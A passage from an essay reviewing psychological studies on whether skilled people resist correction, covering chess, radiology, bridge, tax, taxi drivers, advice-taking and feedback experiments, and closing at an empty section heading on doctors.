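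*The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess* (Sheridan and Reingold, 2013) reports a larger study, which tracked the eyes of 17 experts with an average rating of 2223 and 17 novices (unrated club players) while they chose the best move in a series of positions. In one position, a move that resembled a familiar checkmate was good but not the best. Eight experts and eight novices chose it. These 16 players kept looking at the area of the board around the familiar move until they answered, while the nine experts who found the best move gradually looked elsewhere.

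The groups were so small that the true rates could easily differ by 30 percentage points in either direction, so the equal numbers don't show that skill made no difference. Two of the eight experts who chose the familiar move explained that they believed it was checkmate, compared with four of the eight novices.

Time spent looking at a region can also be misleading. The experts who found the best move looked back at the familiar corner more often than the other players did, but more briefly each time. Some were apparently working out how their new move would affect the pieces there. Sheridan and Reingold recommend counting separate looks as well as total time, because a player who keeps returning to a region may be making good use of it.

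In three other positions the familiar move was a blunder. All of the experts and most of the novices avoided it, and both groups gradually looked away from it. Sheridan and Reingold suggest that the blunder served as feedback that the players' first idea had failed, which gave them a reason to look for another. The comparison is imperfect because only one position had a good familiar move, and it always came before the other three. Their explanation is still plausible, since a good move gives a player little reason to keep looking.

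But a bad move is only useful as feedback if the player can tell it is bad. In one position from Bilalić and colleagues' second experiment, the familiar move led to a forced loss. A quarter of the grandmasters and international masters still missed the right move, as did most of the candidate masters. This was the hardest of the four positions for the strongest players.

### Beyond chess

In some experiments outside chess, people with more knowledge have done worse than people with less. In one that Jennifer Wiley published in 1998, people saw three words and looked for a fourth that goes with all of them. For "plate", "broken" and "shot", the answer is "glass". A baseball fan may think of "home plate" and get stuck on "home", which goes with "broken" but not with "shot". The more people knew about baseball, the worse they did on misleading puzzles like this one.

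Bilalić and colleagues object that knowing about baseball does not make anyone an expert at word puzzles. This is fair, and it limits what we can conclude from Wiley's result about experts working in their own field. But people often use what they know outside the area where they learned it, often without noticing. Specialists who are flexible within their field can still be misled by their knowledge of it when they work on something else.

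In medicine the best-known parallel is "satisfaction of search", in which a radiologist who has found one abnormality on a scan misses another. A specialist quoted in Radiology Today argues that the name is misleading, because eye-tracking studies show that radiologists keep searching after the first finding. The chess candidate masters also kept searching, mostly in the wrong place, so the two effects may still be similar.

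In a related experiment, which Physician's Weekly summarises, Lauren Williams, Trafton Drew and colleagues asked radiologists to search chest scans for lung nodules, which are small growths in the lung. The last scan also showed a breast mass 9.1 centimetres across, and 66% of the radiologists did not report it. Neither experience nor performance on the nodule task predicted who would miss the mass. In a follow-up study, 30 radiologists searched for a broader range of abnormalities, and only 3% missed it.

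Skill may help people get past a first idea of their own without helping them notice things that nobody asked them to look for. That would reconcile this result with the chess results, where skill helped a great deal. The chess players' own knowledge drew their attention to the smothered mate, whereas the researchers' instructions drew the radiologists' attention to the lungs. The follow-up result suggests that a broader instruction can prevent most of these misses.

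More recent work has applied the idea to statistics. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* discusses problems in which people work out how likely something is from a test result. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 parcels contain a banned item, and that a scanner flags 8 of those 10 and 99 of the other 990. Of the 107 flagged parcels, 8 contain a banned item, so the chance for a flagged parcel is about 7%. This calculation is fairly easy with counts and much harder with percentages. Yet an earlier study by Weber and colleagues found that many people who received the counts converted them into probabilities and so lost the benefit. The conversion looks like a habit from school mathematics, although it may also reflect a belief that a proper answer should use probabilities.

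### What happens without a correction

The chess players answered without being told that a better move existed, so the experiments tested whether they noticed a problem, not whether they would accept a correction.

After the eye-tracking study, Bilalić and McLeod told the players that the short checkmate had also been available in the earlier position. One of them replied, "No, it is impossible", and insisted that it must have been a different problem. We can't conclude much from one surprised remark, especially since a chess player can settle the matter by looking at the board again.

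People also don't always notice feedback they already have. In *Quantifying human performance in chess*, Chowdhary, Iacopini and Battiston (2022) analysed more than 120 million games by almost a million players. They found that players often failed to recognise which openings (the first moves of a game) worked best for them, even though their own results showed this. Experts repeated the same openings more than beginners did, but they used a broader range of replies within those openings, so the repetition was not necessarily a sign of rigidity.

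Even a vague prompt can lead some people to try a better solution. Sarah Pope and other researchers used a touch-screen version of the Luchins problem, in which participants learn a sequence of steps and can later skip it by touching a triangle directly. In *Optional-switch cognitive flexibility in primates*, Pope, Fagot and colleagues note that baboons readily switched to the shortcut, while humans mostly kept to the sequence they had learned. Pope also gave the task to Westerners and to the Himba, a semi-nomadic people in Namibia. The American broadcaster KQED (2019) reported that about 40% of the Himba used the shortcut, a larger share than among the Westerners. Halfway through, Pope told everyone, "Don't be afraid to try new things." After that, about half of the Westerners tried the shortcut, while the figure for the Himba did not change.

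Many of the Westerners were evidently able to drop the learned method but had not thought they should. None of these people were experts at the task, so the result may not carry over to chess masters. But the candidate masters who missed the shorter checkmate had unlimited time and typically stopped looking after about eight seconds. If someone had told them there was a mate in three, they would probably have looked longer.

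## Experiments that change the rules, the setting or the movement

The chess masters could keep using what they knew, because the familiar checkmate still worked. In other experiments, researchers changed the task so that part of the experts' knowledge was out of date, and usually told them about the change. This is closer to being corrected. The results are mixed, though people often cite them as evidence that experts are rigid.

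### Bridge with new rules

The best-known example comes from bridge, a card game in which players first bid on how many rounds they expect to win and then play out the cards. In 1989 Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg published an experiment in which experts and novices played a modified version against a computer. Some changes affected only how the game looked, as renaming the suits would. Others affected its deeper structure, as a new rule about who leads each round would. Bilalić and colleagues report that the structural changes gave experts more trouble than novices, while the novices had more trouble with the changes in appearance. Wiley (1998), in *Expertise as mental set*, says the experts had trouble with a change to the bidding procedure.

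The experts still played the modified game better than the novices. They could lose more and still finish ahead, like the expert in the earlier example, who drops from 90 points to 70 while a novice drops from 50 to 45.

The expert in that example may not have adapted worse than the novice. The expert lost 22% of the original score and the novice only 10%. But suppose that playing cards at random would score 40. Then the expert's lead over random play fell from 50 points to 30, a loss of 40%, while the novice's fell from 10 points to 5, a loss of 50%.

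Frensch and Sternberg's result is harder to explain by experts simply having more to lose. The experts were the stronger players whichever change was made, so if that were the only reason, changes in appearance should also have hurt them more than novices. A better explanation is that experts plan around the structure of the game, so they play worse when it changes, while novices rely more on how things look.

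Bilalić and colleagues' more basic objection is that changing the rules creates a new game, in which bridge experts are not experts. They make the same objection to a 1995 experiment by Heiko Hecht and Dennis Proffitt, in which waitresses and bartenders were worse than other people at judging the angle of the water's surface in a tilted container. Serving drinks without spilling them is a different skill from answering a question about the water's angle.

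The objection works well for the waitresses but less well for the bridge players. Real corrections often change the task in this way. When a government abolishes a tax deduction or a hospital replaces its surgical equipment, professionals have to do the new version of the job, and being expert only in the old one doesn't excuse their mistakes. If every change of rules created a new domain, no expert could fail to adapt within their own domain. Still, the bridge experiment tested whether experts could adjust to a change in the game, not whether they would listen to someone who pointed out a mistake in the game they knew.

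### Tax practitioners and earlier cases

Tax is a useful test because new laws and rulings are a normal part of the work. *Analogical transfer and expertise in legal reasoning* (Marchant, Robinson and colleagues, 1991) compared students on an introductory tax course with experienced practitioners from multinational accounting firms. In the first of three experiments, everyone read a decided case and then worked on a tax problem. The case was analogous to the problem for some people but not for others.

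For example, suppose a court has refused to let a dentist deduct the cost of a boat used to entertain patients. An adviser's next client is an architect who entertains customers at a hunting lodge. The adviser has to recognize that the boat ruling probably applies to the lodge, even if they have often claimed such expenses for clients.

In the first experiment, people made only limited use of the analogous case, and the practitioners did about as well as the students. In the other two experiments, the researchers tried to help by having people study the case in a way that suited the later problem and by giving them several analogous cases. This helped the students but made the practitioners less likely to apply what they had read.

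When the researchers looked more closely, they found that the less experienced practitioners had responded to the help as expected, but the more experienced ones had not. Marchant and colleagues concluded that the most experienced people had a well-practised tax rule that interfered with the new information, and that the extra help had reminded them of it. If so, a trainer who goes over an old rule before introducing a new one could make things worse for the people who know the old rule best.

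The researchers came up with this explanation after seeing a result they had not predicted, so it needs more support than one set of experiments. Experienced practitioners might also have had better reasons than students to doubt that a ruling about one taxpayer settled the case of another, though this would not explain why extra help made them do worse. Wiley summarises the study as showing that expert accountants were less likely than novices to apply new information about a law that disqualified certain standard deductions. This summary leaves out the first experiment, in which the groups did not differ, and the less experienced practitioners, who did not have this trouble.

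### Baseball fans and word puzzles

Wiley's own experiments used the word puzzles from the previous section, in which baseball fans got stuck on "home plate". *Negative Effects of Domain Knowledge on Creative Problem Solving* (Wiley, 1997), an earlier report of this work, describes two experiments. In the first, 24 students had 30 seconds to solve each puzzle and later took a 45-question baseball quiz. Wiley put the 12 who scored below 15 in a low-knowledge group and the other 12 in a high-knowledge group.

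The second experiment, with 40 people, also tested whether a few minutes of exposure to the wrong answers could have the same effect as knowing about baseball. Before the puzzles, half of each group did a short memory task that contained those answers.

| Share of puzzles solved | Neutral puzzles | Baseball-misleading puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, low knowledge | 50% | 40% |
| First experiment, high knowledge | 50% | 15% |
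| Second experiment, low knowledge | 53% | 46% |
| Second experiment, high knowledge | 64% | 27% |
| Second experiment, low knowledge, after seeing wrong answers | 58% | 32% |
| Second experiment, high knowledge, after seeing wrong answers | 58% | 36% |

The two groups did equally well on neutral puzzles in the first experiment, so the high-knowledge group was not simply worse at this kind of task. Their baseball knowledge hurt them on puzzles where it suggested a wrong answer, and it didn't help on puzzles where the baseball word was correct. They solved 38% of those, and the low-knowledge group solved 40%.

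The memory task lowered the low-knowledge group's performance almost to that of the high-knowledge group. A few minutes of exposure to the wrong answers therefore did most of the harm that years of following baseball did. The high-knowledge group were hardly experts, since nobody in either experiment answered more than 33 of the 45 quiz questions correctly.

Everyone in the second experiment tried the puzzles twice, with the second attempt coming either immediately or after a break of about 10 minutes. The low-knowledge group improved more after a break, and the high-knowledge group improved more without one. Wiley attributes this to baseball knowledge coming back to mind each time a fan returns to a puzzle, so fans do better to keep working until they get past it. But most of the difference came from the neutral puzzles, which had nothing to do with baseball. Among fans who had not done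 the memory task, those who tried again immediately solved 56% of the neutral puzzles they had missed, compared with 21% for those who took a break. The figures for the misleading puzzles were 12% and 11%. Each figure comes from only about five people, so the result is weak evidence about how experts should use breaks.

*When two heads are better than one expert* (Wiley and Jolly, 2003) describes later work in which hints about the solution, given during a break, helped people, but warning them not to use their baseball knowledge did not. This makes sense if the fans couldn't think of anything else. They can already see that "home" may be wrong, and a warning doesn't help them think of "glass".

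Wiley and Jolly then had people solve 10 misleading puzzles in pairs. Pairs of two fans and pairs of two low-knowledge people each solved about six, while mixed pairs solved about eight. The researchers had expected mixed pairs to solve about six, based on earlier solution rates, with four coming from the low-knowledge partner and two from the fan. Each partner in the mixed pairs supplied about half of the correct answers, so the low-knowledge partner was not solving all the puzzles alone. Pairs that included a fan also said more of the wrong baseball answers aloud, which may have helped them move on to other answers.

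There were only seven pairs of each kind, and the difference between the mixed pairs and the pairs of fans was not statistically significant. The pairs also had two minutes per puzzle, while people in the 1997 experiments worked alone and had 30 seconds. The extra time can't be the whole explanation, because the low-knowledge pairs had it too and did worse than expected, but it may have helped the fans more.

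### A new town and a changed London

Licensed London taxi drivers must learn the layout of more than 25,000 streets, and their training often takes four years. In *The effect of navigational expertise on wayfinding in new environments*, Woollett and Maguire (2010) tested how well 20 of these drivers could learn somewhere new. They compared the drivers, who had an average of 13 years' experience, with 18 other men from Greater London of similar age, schooling and reasoning ability.

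Everyone watched a film of two overlapping routes through an Irish town. After four viewings, they answered questions and drew a map. The drivers were no better at recognising scenes from the town, but were better at putting landmarks in order along a route and drew much fuller maps. They had evidently learned something about how to learn a city that they could use outside London.

In a separate session, the drivers watched a sequence of photographs that mixed real London streets with streets from Bath, a city with similar buildings. They were told that part of the area had been rebuilt after many buildings collapsed. They again had four viewings and then drew a map. The table shows how much of each area people included on their maps, as a percentage of the maximum.

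| | Drivers, real London | Drivers, Irish town | Drivers, rebuilt London | Other men, Irish town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road segments | 69% | 57% | 34% | 34% |
| Road junctions | 55% | 54% | 32% | 33% |
| Landmarks | 37% | 43% | 29% | 31% |
| Points for placing landmarks correctly | 32% | 33% | 23% | 21% |

On these measures, the drivers remembered the rebuilt parts of London about as well as the men without their training remembered the Irish town, so their usual advantage disappeared. But they had more trouble fitting the pieces together. On a five-point scale for how well the map was oriented, the drivers averaged 1.7 for rebuilt London and 3.6 for the Irish town, while the other men averaged 2.7 for the Irish town. One driver said, "I couldn't link the old with the new," and on average the drivers drew only one of the three junctions that joined the old streets to the new ones.

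Woollett and Maguire suggest that the drivers' memories of the real streets competed with their memories of the new ones. This is plausible, but we can't tell how much of the difficulty came from being an expert. Fitting new streets into a familiar area may be harder for anyone than learning a separate town, and the other men did not take the London test because they did not know the city well enough for a fair comparison. The photographs may also have been harder to learn from than the film, though the researchers doubted it.

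The number of years the men had driven a taxi was not related to their results on any of the tests, which is another reason for caution. If each year of driving made the old map harder to change, a driver with 25 years' experience should have struggled more than one with six months'. But a study of 20 drivers could easily have missed a modest relationship, and even the newest driver had already learned the whole map in training.

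Taxi drivers also regularly cope with changes to London's roads. Woollett and Maguire point out that these changes are usually gradual and that drivers can travel the altered routes repeatedly. Several drivers compared the test to the opening of Canary Wharf, a large new business district. They said they had eventually learned their way around it, but it had taken a long time.

### Slow to change or unable to change

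The drivers' experience at Canary Wharf points to a problem with nearly all of these studies. A skilled person may do badly just after a change because they can't learn the new way or because they haven't had time to learn it yet, and researchers can't tell which from a single session.

The same problem comes up in much simpler tasks. In the letter-swapping experiment by Shiffrin and Schneider, people knew exactly what had changed, but their old habits still got in the way. In another experiment, people practised sorting images into categories for more than 10,000 trials, and then the researchers switched the positions of the response keys. The people had nothing new to learn about the images, only which key to press, yet they became slower and less accurate and hardly recovered over the next 600 trials. This shows how hard a practised movement can be to change, but 600 trials is less than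 6% of the practice they had already had, and it would be surprising if that were enough to replace the old movement.

Athletes and typists face a longer version of this problem when they change their technique. Suppose an office worker who types 60 words a minute with two fingers switches to all ten on a colleague's advice. The worker's speed drops to 25 in the first week, then rises by 3 words a minute each week until it levels off at 75. The worker will be slower than before for nearly 12 weeks, and faster after that. A researcher who tested only the first week would conclude that the new method was much worse, while one who tested after six months would conclude that the worker had adapted well.

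The worker may also have a good reason to refuse. If they type for the same number of hours each week, they will not make up for the lost typing until about week 28. Someone retiring in six months should probably stick with two fingers. A beginner who types 20 words a minute with two fingers and could start at 25 with ten would lose nothing by switching. So skill can make people less willing to change a method, even if it doesn't affect their ability to learn, because they have more to lose while they learn the new one. An athlete with a competition next month is in the same position as the retiring worker, while one starting a long break from competition has time to get worse before improving.

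To measure rigidity, a study would therefore have to follow people until their performance levelled off. If skilled people ended up worse at the new method than beginners who had practised it equally long, the old skill would have done lasting damage. If they only took longer to reach the beginners' level, the damage would be temporary, and an employer could deal with it by allowing more time.

### Business owners and a simulated company

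Changing conditions can also be part of the task, as in running a business. Güss, Edelstein and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing Business Experts and Novices in Complex Problem Solving*, asked 140 people to run a simulated chocolate company for 19 simulated months, which took about two hours. The participants were 25 small business owners, 49 business students and 66 psychology students. The simulation had more than 1,000 variables, and participants made decisions about areas such as staff, advertising and production.

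The researchers measured flexibility by counting how often people changed their spending from one month to the next. The owners changed what they spent on advertising and staff almost every month, while the students did so every second or third month. The owners also studied the situation longer before getting started, spending an average of 28 minutes on the first two months, compared with 20 for the business students and 18 for the psychology students. Güss and colleagues conclude that the results support the view that experts are flexible.

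The owners were not stuck in a routine, even though they were on average more than 20 years older than the students. But the flexibility score measures how often people change their decisions, not how well they respond to feedback. A manager who raises the advertising budget in March, cuts it in April and raises it again in May would get the highest possible score, even if the sales figures didn't justify any of the changes.

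The simulation's results only partly address this concern. People who made more changes to staff and advertising tended to finish with more money, and changes to staff still predicted success after the researchers controlled for other factors. This suggests that many of the changes were useful, although people whose companies were doing well may have had more money to spend on changes. The owners lost less money than the students in one analysis, but the difference was barely significant, and a second analysis, of the groups' progress over time, showed no reliable difference. Only 9% of all participants finished with more money than they started with.

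The tax practitioners and taxi drivers had to deal with information that conflicted with specific things they had learned, whereas the business owners encountered nothing that contradicted the methods they used in their own businesses or the rules they had followed for years. The owners were exploring a new company, so their situation was more like that of the taxi drivers in the Irish town, where expertise was a clear advantage.

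## Experiments on how skilled people take feedback and advice

The business owners had to judge for themselves, from their companies' results, whether a decision had been a mistake. In experiments on feedback and advice, someone tells the participants how they are doing or suggests an answer. However, many of the "experts" in these experiments have little or no expertise.

### How far people move towards an adviser

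In the usual design, a person estimates a number, sees an adviser's estimate, and then gives a final answer. The weight of advice is the fraction of the distance to the adviser's estimate that the person moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone guesses that a jar holds 400 coins, hears that an adviser guessed 600, and settles on 460. They have moved 60 coins out of the 200 between the two guesses, so their weight of advice is 30%. Someone who ignores the adviser scores 0%, and someone who adopts the adviser's estimate scores 100%.

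*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, people moved their estimates 39% of the way towards the advice they received. The figure was 32% when the adviser's description suggested low-quality advice, 37% when the description was neutral, and 48% when it suggested high-quality advice.

Researchers often compare these figures with 50%, the optimal weight when the person and the adviser are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated. Under those assumptions, moving 50% of the way toward the advice reduces a person's typical error to 71% of its original size, and moving 39% reduces it to 72%, so the difference is very small. But some people may make bigger mistakes than the average suggests. If 78% of people went halfway and the other 22% ignored the adviser, the average would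 also be 39%, but those who ignored the adviser would not reduce their error at all.

Moving only 48% of the way toward a good adviser's estimate may be a more serious failure. Suppose a person's typical error in estimating a building job is 2 weeks and the adviser's is 1 week. Moving 80% of the way would be best and would leave a typical error of 0.89 weeks. Moving 48% leaves 1.15 weeks, which is worse than copying the adviser. People can also move too far. If the adviser's typical error is three times the person's, moving 32% of the way makes the person's typical error 18% larger than if they had ignored the advice.

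Only what people heard about the adviser independently predicted how far they moved toward the advice. Bailey and colleagues left the advice's accuracy out of their main analysis because they could judge it for only 35% of the results. They also found signs that studies with weak results had gone unpublished. If so, the true average is probably below 39%.

The meta-analysis doesn't show whether skilled people take less advice, because it did not cover the expertise of the person receiving it. One sample consisted of 199 professionals, who moved 40% of the way towards the advice, but they were estimating the cost of holidays and furniture. The average age of a sample did not predict how far people moved, though only one study included adults over 65. The meta-analysis still gives a useful baseline. Most people without expertise move about a third of the way towards another person's estimate,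 so moving that far is not a sign that an expert is unusually stubborn.

### Chess players and a stronger adviser

In *When Expert Advice Fails to Reduce the Productivity Gap*, Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul (2025) tested whether skill matters by measuring the skill of 102 tournament chess players in Lebanon and giving them advice of known quality. Each player judged 20 positions by choosing one of four evaluations, which stated who was ahead and whether the lead was small or large. After every ten positions, the players saw an adviser's answers and could change their own. The researchers picked one answer at random and paid the player $10 if it was correct.

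One adviser was an international master who got 75% of the positions right and was rated 2335, higher than any of the players. The other was an unrated casual player who got 15% right, which is worse than guessing. About half the players knew which adviser they were hearing from. The rest knew only that it was equally likely to be either.

Bouacida and colleagues divided the players into a stronger and a weaker half by rating. They also calculated how well each player would have done by following the adviser whenever the adviser was more accurate overall than the player. When players did not know who the adviser was, this rule used the two advisers' average accuracy.

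| With the master's advice | Stronger half | Weaker half |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before advice | 41.2% | 32.9% |
| Correct after advice | 50.8% | 42.5% |
| Actual gain | 9.6 points | 9.6 points |
| Further gain available from the rule | 22.0 points | 30.0 points |

The last row shows how much the players gave up. Adding it to their scores after advice gives about 73% for both halves, with almost no difference between them. The stronger players actually got about 30% of the improvement available to them, and the weaker players about 24%.

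So the weaker players lost more by ignoring good advice, because the answers they kept were worse. They don't seem to have been more stubborn. When players disagreed with an adviser they knew to be the master, the weaker half kept their own answer 47% of the time and the stronger half kept theirs 53% of the time. The novice in the earlier building example had more to gain from a correction than the expert did for the same reason.

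Players in both halves kept their own answers too often. If a player and the master make mistakes independently, and exactly one of them is right about a position, the master is right about 81% of the time for the stronger half and 86% for the weaker half. The stronger players had slightly more reason to trust themselves, but both halves should usually have switched to the master's answer.

The stronger players' behaviour looks more sensible when they didn't know who the adviser was. They then kept their own answer in 80% of disagreements, compared with 64% for the weaker players. But they had little to gain by switching, because they were right 42% of the time on their own and the two advisers were right 45% of the time on average. The weaker players had more to gain, since they were right only 31% of the time on their own. Looking only at how often people took the advice would therefore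 make the stronger players seem more rigid than they were. The players couldn't have known these exact figures, though, and probably didn't expect the casual player to do worse than chance.

The comparison between 22 and 30 points needs some caution because Bouacida and colleagues had not planned it, and thought of it only after seeing how little the players used the advice. Among players who knew which adviser they had, the difference was smaller (21.1 and 27.7 points) and not statistically significant. Their planned tests found no sign that good advice narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker players, though the experiment was only large enough to detect a big effect.

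The experiment also covers little of the upper range of skill. Only 54 players had an official rating, and their average was 1490, about the same as the class C players in the earlier experiments, none of whom could find the shorter checkmate. The results show that moderately good players are about as reluctant to take advice as weaker ones, but grandmasters might behave differently.

Bouacida and colleagues suggest that overconfidence or a wish to stay in control may have made the players reluctant to change their answers, but a questionnaire about how much people like to be in control did not predict who kept theirs. The researchers doubt that the weaker players misjudged their own ability, because players can learn their level from their chess ratings. However, nearly all of the weaker half had no rating. The researchers also note that using advice well during training may make players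 stronger, so skill need not be the cause of using advice well.

### Who asks to hear about mistakes

Finkelstein and Fishbach, in *Tell Me What I Did Wrong*, proposed that people seek more criticism as they gain expertise. In their explanation, a beginner who hears that they are doing well takes it as a sign that the goal is worth pursuing and within reach. Someone already committed to the goal doesn't need that encouragement, and takes hearing about a weakness as a reason to work harder.

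The results fit this idea, but the people they call experts vary a great deal:

| Activity | "Experts" | "Novices" | Interest in hearing what to improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning French | Advanced students, with an average of 6.6 years of French | Beginning students, with an average of 2.1 years | 5.5 against 4.9 on a seven-point scale |
| Helping the environment | Regulars at campus environmental groups | Students in no such group | 92% against 74% chose it |
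| Nail care | Women led to feel that they did their nails often | Women led to feel that they did so rarely | 100% against 74% chose it |
| Typing German text | People who had done six short trials | The same people after one trial | 82% against 50% chose it |

Only the French students come close to differing in skill in the usual sense. The advanced students were less interested than the beginners in a teacher who focuses on what students do well, and more interested in one who points out mistakes, although the second difference was not quite statistically significant. Across all the students, those who had studied French longer were more interested in hearing about their mistakes (correlation of 0.31). Students who dislike criticism may also be more likely to give up French, which would leave the more tolerant ones in the advanced classes.

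In the nail-care experiment, Finkelstein and Fishbach made some women feel like experts by changing the answers they could choose from when asked how often they had a manicure. Most women could feel like frequent users when the highest option was "more than once every 2 years", but not when it was "once a week". The women in the "expert" group actually did their nails slightly less often than the others, about nine times a year compared with 11.

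The typists counted as experts only because they had been typing for three minutes. In a longer version with 15 trials, some people got feedback after the first trial and others just before the last. The early group then typed more words correctly if the feedback had been positive (19.1 words against 17.3), and the late group did better if it had been negative (16.2 against 14.5). But the late group typed fewer words than the early group, perhaps because they were tired. If expertise means reliably better performance, the "novices" in the early group were the more expert ones. Finkelstein and Fishbach recognise this problem and conclude that expertise "as a frame of mind" matters more here than actual skill.

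Some of these experiments measured what people would donate or spend, not whether they followed the advice. In the environmental study, the researchers told some people that their recycling was ineffective and that they should sort items more carefully, then asked how much of a possible $25 lottery prize they would give to Greenpeace. After this criticism, members of environmental groups offered an average of $8.53, compared with $1.24 for other students. After praise, members offered $2.92 and the others $8.31. These differences are large, but the researchers did not check whether the members sorted their recycling better. Similarly, women who felt like nail-care experts were willing to pay more for a manicure after criticism, although the advice had been to do things like drink more water and moisturise their hands.

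Finkelstein and Fishbach also wrote the feedback in advance, so it did not depend on what participants had done wrong. This was a reasonable way to make the positive and negative versions comparable, but it meant the studies could not test whether people distinguish a sound correction from an unsound one, only whether criticism motivates them. The results suggest that commitment to a goal makes people more willing to hear criticism, and many experts are presumably committed to what they do.

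### Feeling like an expert

Six other experiments suggest that feeling like an expert makes people less open to other people's views. Ottati and colleagues, who ran the experiments, call this the earned dogmatism effect.

In some of these experiments, participants took either an easy or a hard quiz. In the political version, for example, the easy group had to name the current American president and the hard group had to name Richard Nixon's first vice-president (The Psychologist's *Digest, December 2015*, 2015). The researchers also gave participants feedback that reinforced how knowledgeable or ignorant they felt. Those who felt more expert then agreed less with statements like "I am open to considering other political viewpoints". A general-knowledge quiz had a similar effect on how open-minded people said they were in general.

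Another experiment tested their idea that social norms entitle experts to be dogmatic. Participants imagined a party at which either they or a stranger called John ignored the other guests' political opinions. In both cases, they thought this was more justified if the person ignoring the opinions knew more about politics than the other guests. Participants' own feelings of power or cleverness can't explain their judgments about John, so the result is good evidence that people hold such a norm, though weaker evidence that they act on it.

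The main weakness is that the researchers did not measure closed-mindedness through people's behaviour. Two of them, Price and Wilson (2015), answered questions from the public about the work in *Science AMA Series*. When a reader asked about this, Price replied that they had tried to find a good behavioural measure for large online studies, and had considered looking at which news articles people chose to read, but that valid data were hard to get. Without such a measure, we don't know whether someone who has just named the president would be slower to accept a correction about politics.

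Self-reports are also a problem. A person who has just failed a quiz may say they are open to other views because it would be embarrassing not to, while a person who did well may be describing their usual attitude realistically. The groups could then differ in what they are willing to say about themselves but not in how they would treat an argument.

The experiments were also small, with about 30 to 60 participants each. Business Insider's *There's a surprising danger to becoming an expert in your field* describes one with 50 people. With 25 people per group, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the true difference is at least about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large for a short quiz. Six positive results are more convincing than one, but small experiments tend to exaggerate the effects they find.

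In 2018, the psychologist Robert Calin-Jageman tried to repeat the work in *Direct replications of Ottati et al. (2015)* and found the effect with some ways of making people feel expert but not with others. Ottati and other colleagues replied that year with further experiments using what they considered the best manipulations, and the effect appeared. The effect may well be real under certain conditions. But if it depends on how researchers make people feel expert, they need to explain why in a way that predicts which new manipulations will work. Until then, the effect is a poor basis for claims about surgeons or engineers, whose sense of expertise comes from years of work.

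Related studies have used more concrete outcomes. *Inducing feelings of ignorance makes people more receptive to expert economist opinion* (2020) reports the effect in its title, which is roughly the reverse of earned dogmatism. *Dogmatism manifests in lowered information search under uncertainty* measured whether people looked for more information before a final decision. More dogmatic people did so less often, although dogmatism explained only about 1% of the variation, and their first decisions were no more or less accurate. So people can differ in how much information they seek without differing in skill.

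None of this shows what happens to people who really do know more. *Political Expertise and Open-Minded Cognition* (Ottati, Wilson and colleagues, 2018) describes the evidence on actual political knowledge as mixed. This is not surprising, because acquiring knowledge usually involves finding out many times that you were wrong, and a quiz with easy questions leaves that out. Price and Wilson also point out that experts may dismiss an argument because they have heard it before and know what is wrong with it. A geologist who stops listening when someone says the Earth is 6,000 years old would score as closed-minded without missing a sound correction.

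These results may be compatible with those of Finkelstein and Fishbach, though they seem to contradict them. Finkelstein and Fishbach's last experiment used almost the same method. They made people feel knowledgeable about the environment by asking about famous events like Hurricane Katrina, or ignorant by asking about obscure ones. Those who felt knowledgeable then found a critical article about their city's recycling programme more persuasive than the others did. The explanation may be that hearing you are falling short of your own goal is different from hearing that your opinion is mistaken. A head chef, for example, may want to know at once if the sauce is too salty, but have no patience with a waiter's opinion about what should be on the menu. If this is right, people who feel expert could be easy to correct about their performance but hard to correct about their views, and a single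 measure of openness would not show the difference.

### Mistakes that people were sure of

In an experiment published in 2001 by the psychologists Brady Butterfield and Janet Metcalfe, people answered general-knowledge questions, rated how sure they were of each answer, and then saw the correct answers. When they took the test again, they were more likely to correct the mistakes they had been most sure of. Butterfield and Metcalfe called this hypercorrection. The result points against the idea that certainty makes people resist correction, which is a common reason for fearing that experts will resist it.

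One explanation is surprise at being wrong, which earlier studies have linked to successful learning from feedback, as Sinclair, Stanley and Seli (2020) note in *Closed-minded cognition*. People pay more attention when they discover that something they were sure of is false. Another explanation is that people tend to be confident about subjects they already know something about, so the right answer is easier to remember. Someone who is certain that the capital of Australia is Sydney has probably heard of Canberra, while someone who guesses wildly at the capital of Burkina Faso may have to learn the name Ouagadougou from scratch.

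Both explanations suggest that experts could be easy to correct within their own field. A mistake there should surprise them, and they have plenty of knowledge to connect the right answer to. But hypercorrection experiments compare confident answers with unconfident ones, and do not usually compare experts with novices. One person's confidence can vary a lot from answer to answer, and a novice can be completely sure of something false.

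The corrections in these experiments are also unusually easy to accept, because participants have every reason to believe the answer they are shown and nothing to lose by changing their minds. The Lebanese chess players, by contrast, got another player's opinion, which might have been wrong. Someone who readily accepts a fact from an answer sheet could still reject it from a colleague. An expert's confidence may therefore do the most harm when the source is open to doubt, because the expert can use that doubt as a reason not to change.

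People who accept a correction may later return to their original mistake. In a 2011 study, Andrew Butler, Lisa Fazio and Elizabeth Marsh tested people again a week after correcting them. People were still more likely to have corrected the mistakes they had been confident about than the ones they had been less sure of. But when they had forgotten the right answer, they were more likely to go back to a mistake if they had originally been confident about it. The old belief had survived the correction and came back once the new one faded.

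### Help that suits beginners

A skilled person may also fail to benefit from a correction because of how it is explained. Educational psychologists have found that detailed guidance often helps beginners but can hold back people who already know the subject, a pattern they call the expertise reversal effect. Suppose an apprentice and an experienced electrician both have to learn a new wiring standard. The apprentice may need to see every step of an example, but the electrician already knows most of the steps and has to search for the two that have changed, while checking whether the rest match what they know.

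A 2025 meta-analysis by Leonard Tetzlaff and colleagues, *A cornerstone of adaptivity*, combined 60 experiments on how the benefit of assistance depends on what learners already know. Learners with little knowledge learned more when they got a lot of assistance, by roughly half a standard deviation. Those with more knowledge learned more when they got less assistance, by a slightly smaller amount.

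This means a comparison between experts and novices can be unfair even if both get the same correction in the same words. If researchers explain the correction in a way that suits beginners, the experts may learn less from it and seem rigid. The extra help that backfired with the experienced tax practitioners may also have been in the wrong form for people who already knew so much, although Marchant and colleagues blamed the result on an old rule.

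In studies of the expertise reversal effect, the more knowledgeable learners are often pupils or students who know somewhat more than their classmates, so the effect might be larger or smaller for people with 20 years of practice. Most of the experiments also teach new material rather than correct mistaken beliefs. An expert with a false belief may need more explanation than the effect would suggest, at least on that point. For the electrician, a short list of what has changed, with a full explanation of any change that contradicts old practice, would probably work better than either the apprentice's course or a copy of the new standard.

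## Records of how doctors respond to new evidence

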